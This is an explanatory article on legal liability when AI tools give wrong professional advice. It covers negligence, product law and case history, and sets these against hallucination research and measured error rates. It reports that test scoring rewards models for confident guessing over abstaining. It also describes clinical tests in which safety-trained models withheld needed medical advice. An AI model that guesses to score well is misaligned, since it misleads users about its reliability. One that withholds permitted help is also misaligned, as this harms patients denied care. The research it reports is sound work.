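# Professional liability for AI advice that will sometimes be wrong

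## The legal tests and the error measures

Professional liability for AI advice concerns who must pay when a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser relies on a wrong answer from an AI tool and a patient, client or investor is harmed. Some people now ask the tool themselves instead of going to a professional. Every tool in professional use gives some wrong answers. Courts in the United States, England and the European Union mostly handle the resulting claims under rules older than the technology. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, judged against what competent members of the profession would do. Under product liability law, companies that make and sell defective products can be liable, often without proof that anyone was careless.

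Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that marks chest scans as suspicious or clear. A radiologist there has read the results of its trials, uses it only on the kind of patient the trials covered, and looks at the scans herself. The tool marks a man's scan clear although it shows a small tumour. She sees nothing to contradict the tool, and he goes home. Ten months later the cancer has spread and his doctors can no longer cure it.

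The man is fictional, but a similar practice exists. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, DERM, an AI tool that sorts skin lesions, can take a patient off the urgent pathway with limited human input, but only when it finds nothing worrying. The firm argues that the risk of a missed diagnosis is no greater than when people do all the sorting.

### Duty, breach, causation, loss

To win a negligence claim, the man must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his harm, and that the harm is a loss the law compensates.

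Duty is easy to establish against the radiologist. Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* explains that doctors take on professional duties when they start caring for a patient. Outside such a relationship, people are liable only for the risks they create. American courts have found a treatment relationship on as little evidence as a booked appointment, but lawyers usually take on a client only after an explicit understanding.

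A duty is much harder to establish further up the supply chain. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, works through a similar example. A healthcare provider hires a developer, the developer adapts another company's general model, and a data firm prepares the scans. The provider probably owes the patient a duty. It is unclear whether the data firm or the model's maker does, although either may have influenced the error more than the provider did. A person who types symptoms into a chatbot at home has no treatment relationship with anyone, and so can sue only the companies further up the chain.

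To prove causation, the man must show that he would have done better without the breach, so if the tumour was already incurable that morning, his claim fails however careless the reading was. He must also show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Makers might argue that nobody could foresee a particular odd output from an opaque system. The Law Commission considers this argument in the case of a household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. It doubts that the argument works, because a very small risk can be foreseeable and the claimant need not show that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism. With AI, it says, "unexpected outcomes are expected." A maker that publishes an error rate has more or less conceded that errors are foreseeable.

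Even a proven loss is recoverable only if it falls within the scope of the professional's duty. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, in *The evolving standard*, trace this limit to the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*. Lawyers often explain it with the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a climber that his bad knee is sound. The doctor is not liable if the climber then dies in an avalanche.

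### What counts as a breach by a professional

Most of the argument over AI is about breach. In England the governing rule is the Bolam test, from a 1957 trial over psychiatric treatment: a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of peers accepts the practice as proper. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) shows how much latitude this gives professionals. A cardiologist did not offer anti-inflammatory drugs to a 39-year-old man with suspected inflammation around the heart, because he was not in pain and the diagnosis was uncertain. He died the day after his discharge. One expert would have prescribed the drugs, another saw no benefit in them without pain, and the trial judge found neither view unreasonable. The claim failed because a judge applying Bolam does not choose the better of two reasonable opinions.

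The House of Lords limited the Bolam test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a case about a two-year-old boy who suffered catastrophic brain damage when his breathing failed in a London hospital. Under Bolitho, a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, though the Supreme Court expects this to happen only in rare cases.

Under the two rulings, a court would ask whether the radiologist's reliance on the AI was logical and whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported it, as Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* sets out. The trial results help her show that it was logical. Support from peers is less certain while a tool is new, since few of them may have formed a view. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that Bolam nonetheless remains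 the test for clinicians who use AI, according to the legal statement that the taskforce, an industry-led body, published in July 2026.

Under a separate English rule from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of the reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, whatever other doctors usually disclose. *McCulloch* limited this rule by leaving doctors' peers to decide, under the Bolam test, which alternatives are reasonable enough to mention. That limit does not obviously protect a doctor who withholds a tool's known miss rate, but *Montgomery* was about the risks of treatment, and whether it extends to diagnostic software is an open question.

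In an ordinary American injury case, following custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question, because, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932, a whole calling may lag behind in adopting new devices. Doctors were an exception. For most of the twentieth century, according to the textbooks, their customary practice set the standard. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, says the exception is usually justified on the grounds that lay jurors cannot judge medicine and that doctors put patients before profit. He thinks both reasons are weak. His 2000 review found that about 40% of states already used the language of reasonable care, and he says others ignore custom in practice. Peters advised the drafters of the new standard and advocates for it, but he admits that the case law is too muddled for an exact count.

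The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise the common law and often shape it. Under the 2024 revision, providers must use the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", as worded in Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). Juries may now find that a customary practice falls short. States are free to ignore the revision, and Aaron, Robertson and King expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now (*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025).

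Under a strict custom rule, an early adopter of a new tool is exposed to liability, however good the evidence for it, because her colleagues do not yet work that way. Once most of them do, the rule protects everybody, even if the whole specialty checks the tool's output too little. Peters makes this complaint about older medicine, where university physicians told him it was safer to use discredited methods along with their colleagues than to depart from common practice. A competence standard weakens both effects, but it lets a lay jury second-guess a specialty.

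### Bad advice that only costs money

Negligence law compensates people for bodily injury more readily than for purely financial loss. A client who loses savings on a wrong answer therefore often needs a narrower claim, negligent misstatement. The House of Lords recognised this claim in English law in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), where an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's reference for a customer's credit. The court held that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on it. The agency's claim still failed because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". American courts apply a similar rule to people who carelessly supply false information in the course of business.

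This rule easily covers a solicitor or tax adviser who passes on an AI tool's wrong answer. It is harder to apply to the maker of a public chatbot, because most chatbots come with a notice that answers may be wrong, and a court would have to decide whether the maker took on any responsibility and whether the user's reliance was reasonable. A contract between maker and user may settle the matter first. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out that negligence matters mainly where no contract allocates the loss.

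Financial advisers may also owe a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. In the United States, investment advisers owe one under federal law, while in England it depends more on the relationship. Doctors have a comparable duty, and *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) contrasts their fiduciary obligation with AI systems, which operate outside professional ethics. An adviser whose software quietly favours funds that pay her firm a commission breaches the duty of loyalty even if the software makes no arithmetical mistakes. If the software is unbiased but gets a forecast wrong, the duty of loyalty doesn't help the client, who must prove carelessness instead.

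### Three ways for a product to be defective

The man with the missed tumour may have a stronger claim against the company that made the tool. American law sorts product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle, and the maker is liable for it no matter how carefully it made the product. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced it. European and English law have mostly used a single test instead, which is whether the product is as safe as people are generally entitled to expect.

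A manufacturing-defect claim fits AI badly because every copy of the tool is the same, and the copy that missed the tumour was working as built. A design claim is more natural, but it quickly becomes an argument over trade-offs. The maker could have set the tool to flag more scans, which would have caught this tumour but also sent many healthy people for further tests. A claim over inadequate warnings may be the most promising. Drabiak describes contextual bias, in which a system developed at a rich academic hospital gives unsuitable suggestions in a poorer one. A maker that knows this and leaves it out of the instructions has a weak defence.

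Product liability law mostly covers injury and property damage, so it does little for victims of bad legal or investment advice. Lawyers still disagree about when software is a product. The American tests for design and warning defects also depend on what was reasonable, which makes them similar to negligence.

### The price of care and the liability gap

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), another opinion by Learned Hand. In January 1944 a barge full of flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and had he been aboard he could have called for the pumps that would have kept it afloat. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate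 precautions (B). Care is required when

B < P × L.

The court held that the barge should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, and it reduced the owner's damages. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use, which compares the cost of each extra bit of care with the harm it prevents. Courts rarely put numbers into either test, but both rest on the idea that some accidents are not worth preventing.

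That idea produces the liability gap. Suppose the radiologist, the hospital and the maker each took every precaution that was worth its cost. The tool still misses some tumours, including this man's, and no negligence claim succeeds. The Law Commission reaches the same result in its hospital example, where the provider owes a duty but may not have been negligent if it used the tool as intended and otherwise acted reasonably. In England, an NHS trust that uses AI also has a non-delegable duty, Clyde & Co notes, so it remains liable if a contractor carries out the task carelessly. If the contractor was careful too, the duty on its ordinary reading does not help the patient, because he received the care the trust owed him.

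Product liability may not fill the gap either, because a tool that misses one tumour in twenty may not be defective if that rate is on its label.

Lawyers disagree about whether this needs fixing. The Law Commission observes that plenty of harm caused by people already goes uncompensated, and asks whether any particular gap defeats the purposes of liability. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and defends leaving new technology to the general rules of the common law. The argument for fixing it rests mostly on scale. A careful doctor's mistake is a single, unpredictable event, whereas a tool used in a thousand hospitals will make a roughly predictable number of mistakes each year, which its maker can estimate in advance and account for in its price.

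### Counting the errors

"95% accurate" is nearly useless unless you know what it is a percentage of. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 200 of them (2%) have the disease. The tool has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the people who are ill. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it clears 90% of the people who are well.

| | Marked suspicious | Marked clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 190 | 10 | 200 |
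| No disease | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,170 | 8,830 | 10,000 |

The error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong, is 990 in 10,000, or 9.9%. A tool that marked every scan clear would have an error rate of only 2% but would miss everyone who was ill. The false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong, is 980 in 1,170, or about 84%. The false omission rate, the share of negative results that are wrong, is 10 in 8,830, or about 0.1%. So a doctor should expect a "suspicious" result to be a false alarm but can nearly always trust a "clear" one.

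Both rates also depend on how common the illness is among the patients tested. In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the false discovery rate drops to about 30% and the false omission rate rises to about 1.4%, twelve times what it was, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A hospital therefore learns little from a rate the maker quotes from a different setting.

The Hand formula also uses these rates. Suppose a second radiologist costs $50 a scan (an invented figure) and would catch every tumour the tool missed. With a P of 10 in 8,830, rereading the clear scans is worth the money if a missed tumour costs more than about $44,000, which it surely does. If the second reader would catch only one miss in ten, the threshold rises to about $440,000 and the answer is much less obvious. The radiologist in the opening case had already looked once herself, which lowers P and makes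 another reading harder to justify. Whether her care was reasonable therefore depends partly on how often people notice the machine's errors.

### Seven views of who should answer

Under the strictest view of professional duty, whoever gives the advice must check every output and is liable for any error that gets through. A milder view requires only reasonable care from professionals in choosing, using and supervising the tool. Others put the main burden on the firms that deploy AI, which would have to test their models and correct them when they go wrong. Under product liability, the tool's makers would pay for defective advice. Another proposal would limit liability for those who disclose a tool's error rate beforehand. The reasonable-error standard would judge AI against a competent professional and accept the errors that such a person would also make. A no-fault system would pay victims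 without proof that anyone was careless.

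## How often AI advice is wrong and whether the errors can be removed

The liability gap depends on errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented, so makers and professionals both gain if courts treat every wrong answer from an AI tool as one of these. People who see AI errors this way often cite mathematical proofs that language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, must sometimes hallucinate. The proofs are sound, but their results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest.

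### Why a well-trained model invents birthdays

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies models straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This training tends to make a model calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

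Suppose 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appear there only once. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the birthdays in the next batch of similar text will be new to the model. A calibrated model has to reproduce that pattern, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates will also be new. But no rule connects a person to a birthday, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all the new birthdays will be false. Leaving out some small terms, the result is

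hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce it while making the model less well calibrated. The theorem does not imply that a model must invent references, since a published article is usually mentioned in many places. The same is probably true of most court decisions that lawyers cite, though an obscure unreported ruling may be mentioned in very few. The theorem is also no excuse for mistakes in summarising a document that the user supplies, such as a contract or a patient's notes, because the maker can check the summary against the document.

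Nobody can use the formula to work out the error rate of a particular product, either. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that the size of each effect varied a lot with the type of model and the data. The theorem also defines truth narrowly. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia (*Innovation*, 2026).

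### A proof that every model fails somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reached a broader conclusion by a different route. If language models and all possible questions are each numbered, one can define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question instead differs from the answers of every model with the same number or a lower one, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

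This proof defines "truth" solely to make the models fail, and that definition has nothing to do with law or medicine. Errors can also be infinite in number and still be very rare. A legal research tool that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but no client would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts a version of the theorem but argues that the errors can still be very rare.

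The definition of an error matters most for liability. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output per question, so a model that answers "I don't know" normally counts as hallucinating. Professionals are judged differently. A doctor who says she is unsure and refers the patient to a specialist has often met the standard of care.

### Declining to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, replied that hallucinations are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would be of limited use, but it shows that false answers are not mathematically inevitable. It is harder to explain why they survive later training, which is partly meant to remove them.

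Kalai and colleagues blame these errors mostly on how tests are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring. Developers compete on these tests and tune their models to do well on them.

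One proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, the test should deduct nine points for a wrong answer. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 on average, so abstaining is better.

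OpenAI's announcement of this paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older model declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model would still rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reports an experiment on 4,326 questions of this type. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they are accurate only to about a percentage point.

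| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of Gemini's wrong answers and a seventh of its right ones. A law firm would probably accept that loss of right answers, but a developer trying to top an accuracy ranking would not. Telling the models to be careful was less effective. When the question stated a penalty of three or nine points for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

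These findings support the view that wrong answers result partly from the makers' choices. Most of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, which sells these systems, so they were not looking for reasons to blame makers. But the evidence comes from trivia questions, and a legal or medical question often has no single short answer that a second attempt can confirm.

### Three sources of error

Some errors happen because the input lacks information the model needs. If a patient's penicillin allergy is missing from the notes, neither a doctor nor a better model can find it there. A maker can still have the tool ask about allergies before it suggests an antibiotic.

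Other errors come from the limits of the model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in each of ten attempts it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a later model that works through problems in steps, reliably gives the correct answer, one. These errors become less common as models improve. Giving a model a search tool can also reduce them, but a model that finds nothing useful can still guess.

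The third source of error is the maker's decision about when the tool should answer. In the opening case of the missed tumour, suppose the software gave the scan a 60% chance of being clear. Marking it "clear" was a design decision, because the maker could have added a third result, "uncertain, needs a full reading". If the tumour was too small to show on the scan, the error came from the first source, and no threshold would have caught it.

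A single wrong answer can have all three causes if the model lacks a fact, is not capable enough to work it out, and answers anyway. This makes it hard to sort errors by cause afterward, but it also means that abstaining can prevent harm from the first two causes without removing them.

### Measured error rates in law

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the right legal authority is missing. He used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five short statements describes what that case decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, and he added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of the altered passages.

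Grading was automatic because the citing court's own words supply the answer. No lawyers took the test, so it doesn't show whether a junior associate would do better. Most of the models were inexpensive and ran on low reasoning settings, and stronger models might be more cautious. Demir chose the 31% share of missing answers, so it doesn't measure how often real research finds nothing.

He also tested four "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong statement in 30% of the altered passages. Its caution also led it to abstain on 26% of the passages where the right answer was available, while none of the text-generating models did so on more than 8%.

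Wrong citations reach courts. Demir cites a public database, kept by Damien Charlotin, that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should cover this kind of error as well as invented cases, which are only the simplest kind of failure. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

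*Who Checks the Citations?* (Demir, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found no consistent fall in invented citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version from mid-2024.

The figures lawyers quote most often are older. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). A Stanford team led by Varun Magesh then tested commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering. These tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although their makers had marketed some as free of hallucinations. Both studies tested products that are now out of date, so they are better evidence of what makers knew at the time than of how today's tools perform.

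Companies still make strong claims for legal AI. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw, a legal research service, promising "comprehensive reports" with "current and thorough findings" from an AI survey of all fifty states' statutes. A company that advertises this way will find it awkward to argue that its users should have expected gaps.

### Measured error rates in medicine, and the lack of them in finance

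The most careful clinical figures come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which has since been updated with results from systems tested in mid-2026. The study drew 100 cases in ten specialties from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, rewritten so that patients could not be identified. It also included 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed. For each case, three doctors rated many possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm would follow from wrongly taking or omitting them. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was. An AI grader matched each answer to the ratings, and it agreed with doctors about as closely as they agreed with one another.

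Twenty general models and four specialised clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which consult medical sources before answering, did best. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed. A client or a busy doctor will find these omissions hard to spot, because an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

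The figures measure potential harm, and nobody was hurt. The grader was also strict, often marking an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

As a human baseline, Wu and colleagues also had 101 American generalist doctors answer six cases each, with and without AI. Doctors did better with AI but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. The score combines wrong recommendations with missing ones, weighted by severity, so it doesn't show how often an unaided doctor makes a severe error. Answers were also judged against specialist opinion, whereas the law compares a generalist with other generalists, so an answer that fails this test would not necessarily be a breach.

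Patients who ask a chatbot directly may get worse answers. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four chatbots, all now superseded, and judged 5% to 13% of the responses unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026).

None of these tests covers financial advice, and their error rates do not apply to it. Some financial questions have answers that a tool can look up, such as this year's limit on pension contributions, and a wrong answer is a failure of the model or its search. Others depend on facts the client hasn't mentioned, such as her debts. Nobody knows next year's share prices, so a forecast that turns out wrong is an error only if the tool presented it as more certain than the evidence allowed. An overall error rate for financial advice would combine these different cases, so it would be of little use to a court.

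### Is fabrication foreseeable?

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that invented legal authorities are foreseeable because they result from how the models are built. Its example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up.

One paper reduces a language model to a single "attention head", the component that sets how much weight each earlier word gets when the model chooses the next one. It sorts the text of a brief into neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question and fabrication, and represents each type by a few numbers. Given a prompt that mixes facts with the unsettled question, the simplified model first repeats facts, then produces six pieces of correct law, and then switches to fabrication. The paper concludes that fabrication is partly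 predictable, that unsettled questions are the main trigger, and that checking only the first few paragraphs is dangerous because the correct passages come first.

The calculation shows that a very simple system can switch abruptly from good output to bad without any randomness. It does not show that ChatGPT invented the *Mata* cases this way. Restrepo and colleagues chose the numbers by hand, ran no real model, and describe their system as a deliberate simplification. With their numbers, any long enough run of correct law ends in fabrication. Their example also counts against the claim about unsettled questions, because such questions delay the switch. Removing them from the prompt and redoing the arithmetic makes fabrication begin after two pieces of correct law instead of six.

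Restrepo and colleagues' legal conclusion holds even without the physics. After *Mata*, the Stanford results and about two thousand court matters, neither a maker nor a lawyer can plausibly claim to be surprised by invented citations. Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts can already punish lawyers for unverified citations without relying on the physics.

### When an error counts as avoidable

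Foreseeing an error doesn't make anyone liable for it if preventing it would have been too burdensome. Demir's results on abstention allow a rough version of the Hand calculation. He took the most accurate text-generating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and accepted its answer only when a cheap decision model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per 100 questions. Needless referrals to a person, where the right answer had been available, rose from 3.0 to 12.7. Computing costs rose by about 1%. Avoiding each wrong citation therefore required roughly one extra look-up by a lawyer.

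Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless look-up. The two are unlikely to be equally bad, since a wrong citation can lose a case or bring a fine. If a wrong citation is even slightly worse, the check is worth including, and a maker that left it out can't call those nine errors unavoidable. In American product law, the version with the check could be the reasonable alternative design that a design-defect claim needs.

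Makers would struggle to argue that such designs are unusual. *I-CALM* (2026) describes two established approaches: training a model to abstain, or wrapping a finished model in a procedure that blocks doubtful answers. A hospital or law firm that has bought a model and can't retrain it can still use the second. Claimants could also quote OpenAI's announcement, in which the company lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and answers, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

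Abstaining is less attractive in medicine. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the worst AI system. *IatroBench* (2026), a clinical test of six models, scored harm from withheld advice and harm from bad advice separately. All six models caused some harm by withholding advice. The two that its designers had ranked as the most safety-trained did little harm through bad advice but several times as much by withholding advice. The grader was Anthropic's Opus, one of the six models, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. Still, refusing to discuss chest pain does not make a chatbot safe, and a better design would tell the patient to call an ambulance.

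The right threshold therefore depends on the use, and Demir thinks the lawyer or firm should choose it because they know the stakes. If the maker supplies an adjustable setting with honest figures for each level, and a firm picks the loosest one to save time, much of the responsibility plausibly moves to the firm. If the maker fixes the threshold and doesn't disclose it, the maker is responsible for that choice and its results.

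Even a well-chosen threshold leaves some errors. With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro still answered about 9% of the trivia questions wrong, presumably because it made the same mistake twice. A maker can argue much more convincingly that errors like these were unavoidable, at least until someone finds an affordable check that catches them.

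## How courts treated unavoidable error before AI

Long before language models existed, courts were deciding claims about errors that nobody could wholly prevent. The claims involved cervical screening that missed some cancers, donated blood that carried a virus no test could then find, and artificial hips that wore out. Judges reached different results, mostly because they disagreed on two points. The first was whether to look at the single error that hurt the claimant or at how often the product failed. The second was whether wrong information can be a product at all, which often decides whether a victim has to prove carelessness.

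### Four cervical smears

In England's cervical screening programme, screeners examined slides of cells under a microscope, usually six to eight an hour. A screener who saw or suspected an abnormality passed the slide to a checker, who could send it on to a pathologist. Between 1989 and early 1993, screeners in Kent reported four smears from three women as negative. All three women developed invasive cancer and needed surgery that included a hysterectomy. Their claims reached the Court of Appeal in *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999).

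The experts on both sides agreed that even the best laboratories miss some abnormal smears. National standards published in 1996 set the expected detection rate for screeners at 85% to 95%, so missing 5% to 15% was normal. The hypothetical scanning tool with 95% sensitivity would have matched the best screeners.

The health authority's experts thought a competent screener at the time could have reported the slides as negative. Under the Bolam test, such support from responsible peers usually defeats a claim. The Court of Appeal held that it did not settle this one, because the judge had three separate questions to answer:

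1. What was on the slide?
2. Could a screener using reasonable care at the time have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener who knew it was there have treated the slide as negative?

The Bolam test does not apply to what was on the slide, because that is a question of fact. The judge must decide which experts are right, however distinguished the others are. The trial judge found four or five abnormal groups of cells on Mrs Penney's slide, and nobody argued that a screener could reasonably have missed them.

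The remaining question was whether a screener could have seen the cells and still reported the slide as negative. Dr Hudson, an expert for the health authority, agreed at trial that a screener should pass a slide on unless she had "absolute confidence" that it was normal. Nobody could explain how a screener might have told these cells from precancerous ones. The judge concluded that the defence experts' opinion contradicted a rule they accepted, so it failed the *Bolitho* requirement that expert opinion be logical. In effect, the profession already had an equivalent of the "uncertain" result that a maker can build into an AI tool, and the screeners had not used it.

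The health authority objected that referring every doubtful slide would overload the system and distress healthy women. The judges were unconvinced because a false alarm usually led to a repeat smear within a year, while a missed cancer could be fatal.

The ruling did not dispute the 5% to 15% miss rate. Careful screeners will sometimes overlook a few abnormal cells or subtle changes, but the abnormalities on these slides were obvious, so the miss rate did not excuse the errors. The Court of Appeal stressed that a cancer diagnosis after a negative smear does not prove negligence, and the miss rate alone would not have made a screener liable for missing something subtler.

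*Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999) reported that the Department of Health had supported the appeal because it feared courts would demand unattainable accuracy. Twenty years later an Irish judge adopted the "absolute confidence" standard in a case brought by Ruth Morrissey, and doctors there were alarmed too. Business Post's *There's no need to panic over cervical screening judgment* pointed out that the English ruling had not caused a flood of litigation. Ireland's Supreme Court later explained that the profession required absolute confidence of its screeners, but the legal test was still ordinary competence.

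A defendant might argue that an error is reasonable if a second reader makes it too. In 1996 a Birmingham laboratory reviewed one of the four slides and also reported it as negative. The trial judge gave this little weight because he had no evidence of how carefully the laboratory had looked and suspected it had rescreened the slide quickly. Anyone who excuses an AI tool's error because a professional would have made the same one will have to show that the professional was being careful.

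The three questions also apply to the missed tumour in the opening case. A judge would decide what the scan showed, whether a careful radiologist could have overlooked it, and whether a competent radiologist who noticed it could have called the scan clear. The questions are less useful if no person looked at the scan, because the claimant would then have to challenge the hospital's decision to rely on the software alone.

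### One bag of blood in a hundred

In *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others*, decided two years after *Penney*, the High Court judge Burton (2001) dealt with an error that no amount of care could have prevented for much of the period in dispute. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products supplied after 1 March 1988. Scientists announced the discovery of the virus that May, details of the first test came out in 1989, and British blood services began routine testing in September 1991. About one bag in a hundred was infected, and nobody could identify those bags until there was a test.

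The claimants sued not for negligence but under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implements the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive. The Act makes producers strictly liable for defective products, meaning that they are liable even if they were careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The blood authority argued that the public is not entitled to expect the impossible. Burton disagreed, because the directive was meant to spare victims from having to prove fault. He had just heard roughly twenty days of evidence on what the blood service should have done, which he said made the case in effect a negligence trial. He held that whether a producer could have avoided the harm, and at what cost, is irrelevant to whether a product is defective. The product's benefit to society matters only if a fully informed public accepts the risk because of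 that benefit.

The authority also argued that all the bags were equally safe, because each carried the same small risk when it was supplied. Burton called this "a very philosophical approach" and said it would apply equally to a batch of tyres in which one in a million had a weak spot. Ninety-nine bags in a hundred would do no harm, and the hundredth was a "non-standard" product, different from what the producer meant to supply. Doctors knew about the risk but seldom mentioned it to patients, who had not agreed to take it.

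The authority's last argument was the development-risks defence, which protects a producer if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Burton held that the defence is lost once the general risk is known, even if no test can identify the dangerous items. He relied partly on a German case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a crack nobody could have found. The German court rejected the defence because the danger of such bottles was well known. The British government decided not to appeal, because it did not want to cause the claimants more uncertainty (Hansard (2001)).

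If courts followed Burton today, a maker that published its tool's error rate could not use the development-risks defence, because it knew of the risk. Claimants would still have to show that the tool was defective, which depends on what counts as the product. If each answer is a separate product, like a bag of blood, a wrong answer is equivalent to a bad bag and the claimant should win. If the product is the software, every copy is the same, so none is non-standard. Burton did not have to decide this because a bag of blood is clearly a separate product.

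### The American exception for unavoidable danger

In American law, section 402A of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts (1965) made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Its comment k made an exception for products "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use", which are not defective if the maker prepares them properly and gives proper warnings. The main example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had severe side effects but prevented a disease that is almost always fatal. Courts have applied the comment mostly to drugs and vaccines. California exempts all prescription drugs from strict liability for their design, while many other states decide drug by drug.

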